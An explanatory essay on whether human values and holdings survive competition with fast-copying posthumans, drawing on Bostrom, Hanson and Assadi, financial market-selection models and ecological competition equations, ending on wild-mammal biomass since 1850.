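# Losing share or dying out: two tests of whether human values survive competition with posthumans

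## What does it mean for humans to be outcompeted by posthumans?

A posthuman is a successor to present humans with capacities far beyond theirs, such as an uploaded, artificial or heavily modified mind. If posthumans come to exist alongside humans, they may multiply and gather resources faster than humans can. Writers on the long-run future have argued since the 1990s over what would then happen to humans and the things they value. In ecology, when two kinds of organism live off the same resources, the kind that uses them less efficiently usually dies out. Humans might die out in the same way, but because they own property, sign contracts and form alliances, they might instead survive indefinitely beside a faster-growing population, with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguished these two outcomes and judged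 both to be disasters.

### Uploads, copying and subsistence

The clearest example of a fast-multiplying posthuman is the upload, a software emulation of a particular human brain. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared making an upload to porting a program. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without understanding how it works. Similarly, engineers could make an upload without a theory of intelligence. They would model small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, scan one person's brain for the state and connections of every unit, and run the assembled model on a computer. If the model of each unit were good enough, the whole would respond to input much as the original brain did.

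Emulation is a stronger term than simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for a model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings as well as its outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in that person's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

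Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of 2025, no method could record single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. In 2026 people wired a newly released map of the male fruit fly's nervous system into video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explained that "we have not uploaded flies". Artificial minds are a nearer prospect. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, note that AI models already replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing power. They cite the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. The argument about competition applies to both brain emulations and artificial minds, because it requires only that the minds copy quickly.

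Evolutionary fitness is a type's success at leaving descendants or copies, and present-day humans do not maximize it. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would spend his time at sperm banks, and that couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human desires evolved in an older environment and have not adapted to the current one. A few groups already depart from this pattern, such as the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and whose women average nine children. Biology also limits how fast humans can reproduce, since a couple can produce only about one child a year and each child takes about 15 years to mature.

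Uploads would escape the biological limit. A copy starts as an adult with the original's skills and can work at once. Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of an upload population at days or less. Average income rises only while output grows faster than population. Suppose that uploads doubled every week while output doubled every month, an unprecedented rate of economic growth. After a year, one upload would have become about 4.5 quadrillion while output would have grown about 4,000-fold, so average income would have fallen by a factor of about a trillion.

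Long before then, the population would stop growing at subsistence, the point where the poorest copies can no longer pay for the hardware they run on. Colonizing space would only postpone this, because even an expansion at the speed of light brings in resources at a polynomial rate, while unchecked copying is exponential.

Uploads might copy themselves into poverty even if they have no particular wish for more people like themselves. Hanson's example is an upload who practices contract law. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She may well agree if the copy's expected wages would make its life worth living, and she may agree even if the copy has to start out in debt for its own brain and body. If even a few lawyers reason this way, they will keep copying until the wage for contract law drops to the lowest that any one of them will accept. A large part of the profession may then consist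 of copies of one person. Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage would be the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. If a million copies share a million-dollar training cost, it adds one dollar per worker. The wage is then mostly the price of computing, which could be far below what a biological human needs to live.

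Values would shift along with wages. Most people today would refuse to work for subsistence wages, but the few who accepted would supply most of the copies, and each copy would inherit its original's outlook almost perfectly. Hanson expects selection to favor the lineages that earn the highest long-term return on everything they spend, including leisure, rather than those most eager to copy themselves. Uploads who copied recklessly would eventually go broke, and those too reluctant to copy would fall behind from the start.

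### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom asked what such a process might eliminate. He argued against the belief, which he called Panglossian, that evolution will keep producing more complex and more worthwhile forms of life because it has done so thus far. He described two scenarios to show that complexity and intelligence could keep increasing while everything of value disappeared, though he did not predict either one.

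In the first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, some people upload and copy themselves, and researchers learn to isolate cognitive modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that fit a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and the standard spreads. Uploads begin to outsource their own faculties. One rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts, then a language module to phrase her thoughts, and finally leaves her personal decisions to an executive module that scans her goals and manages her assets. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, like people who grow their own vegetables, and over time they lose out.

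The resulting world may be rich and full of intricate, very capable structures, yet contain nobody. Bostrom notes that people value a corporation or a state for what it does for its members, and that a surgeon who removes a module from a brain harms no one if the rest then works better. If neither the modules nor the large assemblies of modules are conscious, no one is left whose welfare counts, and he calls the result "an uninhabited society". He does not object to the switch from neurons to silicon, since conscious machines whose lives went well would count as inhabitants.

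The scenario depends on an empirical guess about efficiency. If a mathematics module works only when engineers tailor it to a particular language module, and both to a particular executive module, the best bundle of abilities might be about the size and shape of a human mind. Bostrom grants this, but replies that human-type minds may be the best design only under the constraints of biological neurons, and that nobody has good grounds for confidence once those constraints are gone.

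In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, consciousness survives, but selection removes the things people do for their own sake, such as humor, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting. These dispositions were adaptive in the ancestral environment, but nothing guarantees that they will be again. The fittest might instead be workers who toil without pause at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" and whose lives contain very little worth having.

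A serious reply is that humans danced and told jokes under the fierce competition of the Pleistocene, so apparently useless behavior can survive selection. The usual explanation is costly signaling. A peacock's tail or a witty conversation advertises fitness because an unfit animal could not produce it. Perhaps posthumans would need to show off too. Bostrom finds this hard to rule out but doubts that we can safely rely on it. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, but uploads reproduce by copying. Auditors who could inspect a mind directly would also prove its quality more efficiently than a poem would. And some costly signals have no value in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their own wealth to outdo rivals. These points weaken the hope without refuting it, which is roughly enough to support Bostrom's agnostic conclusion.

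### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom calls the losers in both scenarios eudaemonic agents, which remain conscious and use resources on things worth having for their own sake. Their rivals are fitness-maximizers, which use all their resources to grow and copy themselves. An upload who still enjoys music for its own sake counts as eudaemonic, so the distinction doesn't depend on whether an agent is biological or software.

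Eudaemonic agents can lose to fitness-maximizers in two ways. The fitness-maximizers may gradually acquire the eudaemonic agents' resources until the eudaemonic agents die out, as normally happens when one type of organism outcompetes another. Or the eudaemonic agents may survive indefinitely, "perhaps in undiminished numbers", but make up a steadily declining fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of the wealth.

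Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could fend off expropriation forever. Even if they could, he thinks the outcome would be a disaster, because fitness-maximizers would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have put to better use. He objects to this lost opportunity, so his objection holds even if no one ends up poorer than before.

Hanson had described the same outcome much more cheerfully ten years earlier. He advised people who do not want to be copied in bulk to get used to their descendants becoming "a declining fraction of total wealth and population". Those descendants' wages would fall, but total wealth would rise, and anyone with a broad spread of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and still grow richer. In a later remark quoted by Econlib, he similarly said that the few future humans who are not robots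 may keep a high standard of living while most of humanity's recognizable descendants live near subsistence.

A group's *holdings* are the total resources it controls, and its *share* is its holdings divided by all the resources that anyone holds. *Absolute extinction* means that the group's holdings or numbers fall to zero. *Relative extinction* means that its holdings fall towards zero as a proportion of its competitors' holdings, whether or not they shrink. These phrases are not Bostrom's, but they correspond to his first and second senses respectively. If humans hold H and their competitors hold C, the human share, H/(H + C), tends to zero exactly when the proportion H/C does. The complaint about lost opportunity involves a further baseline, *attainable holdings*, which are what the group could have held under the best feasible alternative.

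Suppose humans and posthumans each begin with 100 units of resources, and every century human holdings double while posthuman holdings grow a hundredfold. Suppose too that an early deal with posthumans over unowned resources in space could have given humans 5,000 units after two centuries, the most they could feasibly have had. Here is how four outcomes compare at that date.

| Outcome after two centuries | Human holdings | Posthuman holdings | Human share | Shortfall from attainable holdings |
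|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow, posthumans much faster | 400 | 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 4,600 |
| Posthumans seize everything | 0 | 1,000,400 | 0% | 5,000 |
| The two sides strike the early deal | 5,000 | 995,400 | 0.5% | 0 |
| No posthumans ever exist | 400 | 0 | 100% | 4,600 |

Humans own 400 units whether or not posthumans exist, but their share is 100 percent without posthumans and 0.04 percent if posthumans control a million units. Under the deal, humans get the most they could have had and still own only half a percent of everything. Relative extinction depends on the trend in the human share, so a single small figure is not enough to establish it. If growth without the deal continued for a third century, human holdings would reach 800 units while the human share dropped to 0.0008 percent. Bostrom allows that property-owning robots could in theory reduce the fraction held by eudaemonic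 agents while leaving those agents with more.

### A future that nobody chose

Competition can also go wrong in a way that involves neither quantity. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition among states, firms or other actors pushes the world in "a direction that almost no one would have chosen". His historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably have voted against the change if they could have.

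Assadi sees two ways in which posthumans could bring about something similar. Digital minds that copy and edit themselves might evolve to suit their jobs and come to want different things in the process. Or settlers spreading through space might lose ground over generations to those who use every resource to claim more space. Present prosperity is only weak evidence against either outcome. If fixed resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then bring subsistence back. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a podcast interview, he conceded that it is debatable whether human population growth will ever speed up again, but added that digital minds are so easy to copy that a return to subsistence might not require broad agreement.

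Whether a future counts as chosen depends on what people would have chosen beforehand. A guest on Hear This Idea remarked that minds shaped by competition will probably find their world reasonable, but their approval doesn't make that future a chosen one. A bargain counts as chosen even if it leaves every party somewhat dissatisfied, as does competition that someone set up on purpose, such as a regulated market.

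Assadi sets near-term extinction aside, but his definition of an evolutionary future otherwise contains no condition on anyone's survival or share. Relative extinction and an evolutionary future can therefore each occur without the other. A world government could knowingly let posthumans acquire nearly everything, and humans would then undergo relative extinction by choice. The spread of farming left humanity as a whole still owning the entire human economy, but it moved most people into a life they might well have refused. Assadi says that an evolutionary future "is not defined in normative terms", and he leaves open how good or bad one would be.

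Bostrom's distinction raises three questions. The first is when his two outcomes diverge, so that a group's share dwindles to almost nothing while its holdings last or even grow. The second is whether one outcome leads to the other. The economist Anton Korinek fears it might. According to the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he thinks superintelligent machines or enhanced humans could command a growing share of scarce resources and so push ordinary people below subsistence. Both endings are possible in Lo and Zhao's model, where AI can outgrow humans without their help. If enough AI activity benefits humans, both populations grow without limit, and if too little does, human numbers fall to zero. The third question is which outcome matters, and Bostrom and Hanson disagree about it. Both considered a future in which people like us stay alive and keep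 their wealth while their fraction of the whole shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom called it a disaster, while Hanson thought it worth preparing for and, on the whole, accepting.

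## How can a group's share fall towards zero while its holdings grow?

A group's holdings depend on its own growth rate, but its share depends on how that rate compares with everyone else's. A model with two growth rates shows how quickly the share can fall while the holdings rise. Financial economists have built more detailed models, in which each competitor's growth rate follows from what it believes and wants, and have formally defined relative and absolute extinction.

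### Two growth rates

Suppose human holdings H grow at a constant rate g and posthuman holdings P grow at a constant rate r. Both rates are continuous, so after t years human holdings are e^(gt) times their starting level. The human share is s = H/(H + P).

The ratio H/P is easier to follow than the share. It grows at rate g − r, since the growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom. The share can be written as s = (H/P)/(1 + H/P), and differentiating this gives

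ds/dt = −(r − g)s(1 − s)

The share falls if r is greater than g and rises if r is smaller. It loses the most percentage points per year when it stands at one half, where s(1 − s) is largest. Once the share is small, 1 − s is close to one, and the share decays exponentially at rate r − g, getting ever closer to zero without reaching it. If the share starts at s₀, the solution is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − s₀)/s₀) × e^((r − g)t))

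Suppose humans and posthumans each start with half of everything, and human holdings grow at 2 percent a year while posthuman holdings grow at 5 percent. After 100 years the ratio H/P has fallen by a factor of e³, or about 20, so the human share is about 4.7 percent. Human holdings have grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4. After 200 years the human share is 0.25 percent, and humans own about 55 times what they started with. From then on, the share halves about every 23 years, while human holdings double about every 35 years.

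If human holdings instead shrink by 1 percent a year, they fall to 37 percent of their starting value after a century, whatever posthumans do. The human share can then be almost any size, depending on how much posthumans hold.

| Human growth rate | Posthuman growth rate | Human share after 100 years | Human holdings after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 4.7% | 7.4 |
| −1% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.37 |
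| −1% | 2% | 4.7% | 0.37 |
| −1% | −4% | 95% | 0.37 |

The human share is the same in the first and third rows at every date, because the gap between the growth rates is 3 points in both. But humans become seven times richer in one and lose almost two-thirds of what they had in the other. In the last row, they own nearly everything in a shrinking economy. The human share alone therefore doesn't show whether humans are flourishing or dying out.

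Biologists call the share equation the replicator equation for two types. It holds for any two groups with these growth rates, whatever causes the growth, so it is no reason to expect posthumans to grow faster. It also assumes that the rates stay constant. A positive g cannot last forever if total resources have a ceiling, and the gap between the rates might close. The human share tends to zero only if the yearly gaps add up to infinity. If the gap starts at 3 points and shrinks by 3 percent a year, for example, the share falls every year but levels off at about 27 percent.

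### Traders with wrong beliefs

The formal definitions come from a debate about stock markets. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that traders with wrong beliefs lose money to better-informed ones, and so cannot survive or affect prices in the long run. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this the market selection hypothesis, a phrase they coined. Armen Alchian had made a similar argument about firms in 1950, saying that a competitor only has to do better than its actual rivals. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his comparison with a race, in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

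In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2003), Kogan, Ross and colleagues examined Friedman's argument with a model of two traders and one stock. The stock pays a single dividend at a final date T. Until then, the dividend's running value follows a geometric Brownian motion, a random path with average growth rate μ and volatility σ. Each trader starts with half the stock and can trade it against a safe bond at any time, at no cost. Each cares only about how much he can consume at T.

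The rational trader knows the true growth rate, μ. The irrational trader believes it is μ + ησ² and never corrects this belief. His error is measured by η, which is positive if he is an optimist and negative if he is a pessimist. Both traders are equally averse to risk, and γ measures how averse they are. At γ = 1 they have logarithmic utility, so doubling their consumption is worth the same to them however rich they are. Either trader can represent a whole population with the same beliefs and tastes.

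In this model, a trader becomes relatively extinct if the ratio of his final consumption to the other trader's tends to zero with probability one as the horizon T grows. He becomes absolutely extinct if his final consumption tends to zero with probability one. Since the traders consume everything they own at the end, the definitions apply equally to wealth. The limit is taken across economies with longer and longer horizons, rather than over time in a single economy.

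With logarithmic utility the result is easy to see. Each trader buys claims that pay off in the outcomes he thinks likely. The market ends up splitting the dividend in proportion to the probabilities that the two traders gave to whatever in fact happened. The ratio of the irrational trader's consumption to the rational trader's is

exp(−½η²σ²T + ησB(T))

where B(T) is the accumulated random shock, typically about √T in size. The first term grows in proportion to T and eventually swamps the second. The ratio therefore tends to zero for any error at all, however small, and the irrational trader always undergoes relative extinction.

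The irrational trader's wealth also vanishes only if his error is large enough relative to the growth of the total. Kogan and colleagues illustrate their results with μ = 0.12 and σ = 0.18. If these are yearly rates, the dividend typically grows at μ − σ²/2, or 10.4 percent a year. (Volatility lowers growth because an 18 percent rise followed by an 18 percent fall leaves a loss of about 3 percent.) The rational trader ends up with nearly everything, so his wealth grows at 10.4 percent too. The irrational trader's wealth grows at 10.4 − 1.62η² percent, which is positive as long as his error η lies between about −2.53 and 2.53. Any nonzero error in that range leads to relative extinction without absolute extinction.

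That range covers anyone who believes the dividend grows at between 3.8 and 20.2 percent a year when it actually grows at 12 percent. At an error of −2, the irrational trader's wealth grows at 3.9 percent a year, so he gets richer while his share falls. At −4, his wealth shrinks by 15.5 percent a year.

### When the mistaken trader wins

If the traders are more averse to risk, the one with true beliefs may lose his share. When γ is above 1, the rational trader takes less risk than is best for long-run growth, and a moderate optimist, who mistakenly takes more, can outgrow him. According to Proposition 4 of Kogan and colleagues, the irrational trader takes over if η is between 0 and 2(γ − 1), the rational trader takes over if η is negative or greater than 2(γ − 1), and both survive if η is exactly 2(γ − 1).

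Proposition 5 gives the conditions for absolute extinction when the dividend is growing. The irrational trader's wealth vanishes if η lies outside the range

(γ − 1) ± √((γ − 1)² + γ(2μ/σ² − 1))

and the rational trader's vanishes if η lies inside the range

(γ − 1) ± √((γ − 1)² − γ(2μ/σ² − 1))

provided that the quantity under the second root is positive. At γ = 5, with the same μ and σ as before, it is negative, so the rational trader can lose his share but never his wealth.

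| Irrational trader's error η | Growth rate he believes in | Who loses share | Does the loser's wealth vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2.9 | Below 2.5% | Irrational trader | Yes |
| −2.9 to 0 | 2.5% to 12% | Irrational trader | No |
| 0 to 8 | 12% to 38% | Rational trader | No |
| 8 to 10.9 | 38% to 47% | Irrational trader | No |
| Above 10.9 | Above 47% | Irrational trader | Yes |

The rational trader does worst against a rival who believes in growth of about 25 percent. Even then, his own wealth grows at about 5.2 percent a year, half as fast as total wealth.

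Selection in this model favors the trader whose wealth compounds fastest, who need not be the one who does best by his own standards. Kogan and colleagues also calculate each trader's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount he would value as much as his uncertain consumption. For γ above 1 and long horizons, the rational trader's certainty equivalent approaches what it would be if he consumed the whole dividend, even if his share tends to zero. He sells consumption in good outcomes, including very likely ones, and keeps it for the bad outcomes where he would need it most.

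Kogan and colleagues write that absolute extinction implies relative extinction. That is true only if the total does not shrink to zero, which is why Proposition 5 assumes a growing dividend. If μ were 0.01 and σ still 0.18, the dividend would typically shrink by about 0.6 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, both traders' consumption would then tend to zero while the rational trader's share tended to one, so he would undergo absolute but not relative extinction. A catastrophe that destroyed human and posthuman holdings at the same pace would also leave humans with nothing, though their share would hold steady throughout.

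### What economists count as survival

Most of this literature measures survival by share. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004) kept only relative extinction in the definitions of their revised paper and described it as the common one. The choice between share and absolute amount often makes no difference, because many models keep the total within fixed limits. Blume and Easley, for example, say a trader vanishes if his consumption tends to zero and survives otherwise. They assume total consumption stays between two positive bounds, so a trader's consumption tends to zero exactly when his share does.

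Their simplest example works like repeated betting on a coin. Suppose the coin is fair, two equally patient traders with logarithmic utility start with equal wealth, and one of them thinks the probability of heads is 0.6. The ratio of his wealth to the other's shrinks by about 2 percent per toss on average. After 100 tosses he typically has about 11.5 percent of the total, and because the total is constant, he is also poorer than when he started.

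According to Blume and Easley, Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that if all traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive. Hongjun Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) also lets investors differ in patience and aversion to risk. It combines these with the accuracy of each investor's beliefs into a "survival index", and only the investor with the lowest index survives. The total that investors share can grow without limit in Yan's model, so an investor's share can fall towards zero while he gets richer.

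These results assume that traders can bet on every possible outcome. If they cannot, a trader with correct beliefs may be unable to profit from his rivals' mistakes. Blume and Easley construct an example in which such a trader loses his share to an optimist who overestimates the return and therefore saves more.

Two traders can also be evenly matched, as when one puts the chance of heads at 0.6, the other puts it at 0.4, and the coin is fair. Blume and Easley show that each trader's share then comes arbitrarily close to both one and zero infinitely often. Both traders survive by Blume and Easley's definition, but they would fail the stricter test in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which requires a survivor's share to stay above some fixed positive level in the long run. A group with a tiny share may therefore be at a temporary low.

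The difference in growth rates may also depend on who else is in the market. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), types of trader gain or lose share according to their relative performance. If the types complement each other and their costs differ only moderately, the market settles at a fixed mix in which the less rational traders persist. If the types harm each other, that mix becomes a tipping point, and whichever type starts with more than its share in the mix takes over. In *Relative Extinction of Heterogeneous Agents* (2010), Cvitanić and Malamud find that adding a third agent can reverse which of two agents drives the other to relative extinction. A forecast based on humans competing with a single kind of posthuman might therefore be wrong if several kinds compete with one another.

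The economist J. Bradford De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that most irrational traders would lose their market share, but that a lucky few would do so well that the group as a whole gained. Blume and Easley reply that this argument requires an infinite number of traders. In any finite population, if every member's share tends to zero, so does the group's.

### Influence without a share

Friedman assumed that traders who lose their wealth also lose their effect on prices. Kogan and colleagues give a simple counterexample. A stock will pay a dividend between 0 and 1, with larger dividends more likely, and a single investor with logarithmic utility owns all of it. The stock is worth half as much as a bond that is certain to pay 1. A second trader then arrives who wants 99 percent of the dividend if it is less than 0.01, and about 0.01 otherwise. He needs only about 3 percent of total wealth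 to buy this, but his purchase cuts the stock's price to about a quarter of the bond's. The first investor now has almost nothing to consume in the worst outcomes, so he values the safe bond much more relative to the stock. A trader with even less wealth can have about the same effect if he concentrates on even rarer outcomes.

A pessimist makes bets like these because he expects the worst. Kogan and colleagues work through the logarithmic case with an error η of −4. Over a 30-year horizon with no surprises, the pessimist starts out as rich as the rational trader and has 0.56 percent as much by year 20. Over a 400-year horizon, his share is almost certainly negligible by year 100, yet over a wide range of outcomes the stock is still about five times as volatile as it would be with only one type of trader. For long horizons, his influence lasts for 2/(2 − η) of the period, or one third here.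 At an error of −2, his own wealth grows and his influence lasts for half the period.

A trader's influence on prices does not always outlast his share of wealth. A strong optimist bets on good outcomes, where everyone else already has plenty, and his effect on the price disappears along with his share. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) applied a stricter test of influence to traders who consume along the way rather than only at the end. If the traders' relative risk aversion never exceeds some fixed limit, those who lose their share also lose their effect on the prices of basic claims, each of which pays out in one particular outcome. Without such a limit, a trader may keep his influence, which then depends on how much his share fluctuates rather than how large it is. *Price Impact and Portfolio Impact* (Cvitanić and Malamud, 2010) offers a way to reconcile these findings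 with Friedman. A trader has a lasting effect on prices exactly when the market value of his long-run share of wealth is not negligible. A claim on a very unlikely disaster can meet that condition, because people will pay a great deal for consumption in a disaster.

A small group's influence can also make forecasts of its survival wrong. De Long and colleagues reasoned that a group with almost no wealth would leave prices unchanged, and asked whether it could grow at those prices. Kogan and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own model and compare the result with the exact solution. At γ = 5, the reasoning implies that both traders survive for any η between about 4.4 and 40, but in the exact solution both survive only at η = 8. The reasoning fails because a small group can still move prices, and because its members' trades may still depend on unlikely outcomes in which they would be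 rich again.

The arithmetic of shares applies to populations as well as traders, because it does not depend on why one side grows more slowly. Kogan and colleagues note that a trader with wrong beliefs behaves exactly like a trader with correct beliefs who cares more about consumption in some outcomes than in others. The losing trader, though labelled "irrational", could therefore have correct beliefs and want something other than growth, as Bostrom's eudaemonic agents do. The rational trader with logarithmic utility is the closest these models come to a fitness-maximizer, because he holds the portfolio with the highest long-run growth.

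The comparison has limits. Traders do not copy themselves, and Blume and Easley warn that their models are "distinctly not biological", with no counterpart to genetic inheritance. In the model of Kogan and colleagues, the size of the dividend does not depend on who owns the stock, whereas posthumans might create most of the growth they enjoy. Every contract also pays out in full, so nobody can take the losing trader's property.

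The result about influence is the hardest to apply to humans and posthumans. A human minority might move prices if it held claims on things that posthumans would badly need in a crisis. Posthumans that aim for growth would probably pay heavily for such things, since a lineage that loses everything once has nothing left to compound. But moving prices is different from having power. Kogan and colleagues find that, for γ above 1, the irrational trader's effect on prices leaves him worse off than he would be without it, because he drives up the cost of the claims he wants to buy.

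## When does a falling share force an absolute decline?

If there is a ceiling on total holdings, a group's holdings must tend to zero when its share does, as in Blume and Easley's models of traders. A group can undergo relative extinction and keep what it has only if total holdings grow without limit.

If resources are finite, the human share can tend to zero only if humans lose property they once had. Suppose humans own 100 units and never lose any, and everyone together can never own more than a million. The human share falls as posthumans claim unowned resources, but it cannot fall below 0.01 percent. It is therefore inconsistent to predict that resources are finite, that humans will keep their property, and that their share will tend to zero.

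The ceiling may be very high, though. The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second today and might reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run. At 10 percent growth a year, reaching that level would take about 800 years. A group that kept as much computing power as the whole world has now would end up with one part in 10³³ of the total, a share that is above zero but too small to reassure most people.

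Expansion through space increases total resources, but only polynomially, as Bostrom points out. Settlers who spread outwards at a constant speed fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. If resources grow in step with the volume, the total grows by about 3 percent a year in year 100 and by 0.3 percent a year in year 1,000. Posthumans who already own nearly everything can't grow faster than that for long, however quickly they could copy themselves.

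If humans keep what they have during such an expansion, their share falls a thousandfold between year 100 and year 1,000 and keeps falling towards zero, even though they lose nothing. If their growth rate instead stays 3 percentage points below that of the total, their holdings grow until year 100 and then shrink towards zero, because an exponential decline in their share eventually outweighs any polynomial growth in the total. Posthumans who copy themselves faster than the supply of resources grows also have more and more reason to want the resources humans live on.

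### Competition for the same resources

Ecologists have a standard model of two populations that draw on overlapping resources, the Lotka-Volterra competition equations. Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion in a population*, write them as follows, where x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of the two populations:

dx₁/dt = r₁x₁(1 − (x₁ + a₁₂x₂)/K₁)

dx₂/dt = r₂x₂(1 − (x₂ + a₂₁x₁)/K₂)

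Let population 1 be humans and population 2 posthumans. K₁ is the carrying capacity for humans, the number their resources could support without competitors, and r₁ is how fast they multiply when there is plenty of room. The overlap a₁₂ measures how much one posthuman crowds humans, compared with one extra human. It is zero if posthumans use nothing that humans need, and one if a posthuman takes up as much room as another human would. K₂, r₂ and a₂₁ are the corresponding quantities for posthumans.

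To find out who survives, suppose posthumans have filled their capacity and only a few humans remain. Human numbers then grow at the rate r₁(1 − a₁₂K₂/K₁). If a₁₂K₂ is less than K₁, this is positive and humans recover. If it is greater, they dwindle to nothing. The same reasoning applies to a few posthumans in a world full of humans, so there are three kinds of outcome:

- The two populations coexist if a₁₂K₂ < K₁ and a₂₁K₁ < K₂.
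- Posthumans exclude humans if a₁₂K₂ > K₁ and a₂₁K₁ < K₂. If both inequalities are reversed, humans exclude posthumans.
- If a₁₂K₂ > K₁ and a₂₁K₁ > K₂, either population can eliminate the other, and the winner depends on the starting numbers.

Suppose Earth could support 10 billion humans or 100 billion posthumans, and a₂₁ is 0.5. If a₁₂ is 0.2, then a₁₂K₂ is 20 billion, which is more than 10 billion, so humans die out. If a₁₂ is 0.05, then a₁₂K₂ is 5 billion, and the populations settle at about 5.1 billion humans and 97.4 billion posthumans. The table adds cases with larger posthuman capacities.

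| Overlap a₁₂ | Posthuman capacity (billions) | Final number of humans (billions) | Final human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5.1 | 5.0% |
| 0.05 | 180 | 1.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 250 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 250 | 10 | 3.9% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

None of the conditions depend on the growth rates r₁ and r₂. If the overlap is small enough for coexistence, posthumans who copy themselves in a day will fill their own capacity quickly but still can't exclude humans. In the model with two constant growth rates, by contrast, the faster group's share always tends to one. In the ecological model, crowding eventually stops both groups from growing, and then only the capacities and overlaps matter.

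But a small overlap protects humans only while the capacity for posthumans stays limited. At an overlap of 0.05, humans survive beside 100 billion posthumans but die out once the capacity for posthumans passes 200 billion. At any fixed overlap above zero, humans go from losing share to dying out if posthumans grow enough. Human numbers can hold steady while posthuman numbers rise forever only if the overlap is zero.

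Ecologists call zero overlap a separate niche. Humans would not have one automatically. Software has no use for food or oxygen, but it would use sunlight, electricity, metals and land, as humans do, and a field that grows wheat could hold solar panels and computers instead. Humans would therefore probably need either physical distance from posthumans or a law that protects their resources. Posthumans who settled around other stars would take none of Earth's sunlight, so their numbers could grow without increasing a₁₂K₂, the total burden on human resources. On Earth, a law might reserve enough farmland and energy for humans. Distance can also help in ecology. According to *Synthetic Ecosystems*, populations that compete and spread only locally may avoid an exclusion that would occur if they mixed freely.

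### How small is too small?

The equations treat a population as a continuous quantity, so one declining toward zero never reaches it, whereas a real population eventually has a last individual. *The critical domain size of stochastic population models* gives the time for a steadily declining population to fall to one member as −ln(N)/ln(B), where N is the starting number and B is the factor by which the population changes each period. Ten billion people declining by 2 percent a year would reach one person after about 1,140 years.

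Extinction might come much sooner. In species with a strong Allee effect, individuals do so badly in a small population that it dies out once it drops below a minimum number. *Population control methods in stochastic extinction and outbreak scenarios* calls this number the Allee threshold. If the human threshold were 10,000, the same decline would reach it after about 680 years, and the remaining people would then die out without outside help. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for an industrial society, but it could be much higher than the one for finding mates, since a few thousand people could hardly staff hospitals, power stations and chip factories.

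Chance can also drive a population extinct even if it would be stable on average. Badali and Zilman treat each birth and death as a random event and calculate how long two competing populations last before one disappears. For a single population with no competitor, the expected time to extinction is roughly proportional to e^K/K, where K is the carrying capacity. Raising K from 10 individuals to 20 makes that time about 11,000 times longer, so this kind of extinction is no threat to a population of billions. With a competitor, the time still grows exponentially with K as long as the two populations' niches overlap only partly. If the niches overlap completely and neither population has an advantage, nothing restores the mix when it drifts, and the time grows only as a power of K.

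Field data fit this picture. *Scaling the extinction vortex* examined populations that had died out and found that their growth rates varied more from year to year as extinction approached. The deterioration was worse in small-bodied species. Large, long-lived animals spread their breeding over many years, so one bad season harms them less, and humans would presumably share this advantage.

All these thresholds concern absolute numbers. Ten billion humans are equally safe from random extinction whether they make up all of the world's population or a billionth of it. A small share puts them at risk only if it comes with a small or shrinking supply of what they need.

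### Wild mammals since 1850

Wild mammals have already gone through something like this, with humans as the faster-growing competitor. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated the biomass, or combined body weight, of all the world's mammals since 1850. According to Weizmann USA's *Protecting Our Planet*, the biomass of wild mammals on land and at sea fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million. Over the same period, human biomass rose by roughly 700 percent and domesticated animal biomass by 400 percent. Together, humans and domesticated animals now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes. Nature Asia describes the fall in wild mammals more cautiously, as more than half. Nautilus (2025) reports that wild mammals made up around half of all mammal biomass in 1850 and roughly 5 percent in 2020.

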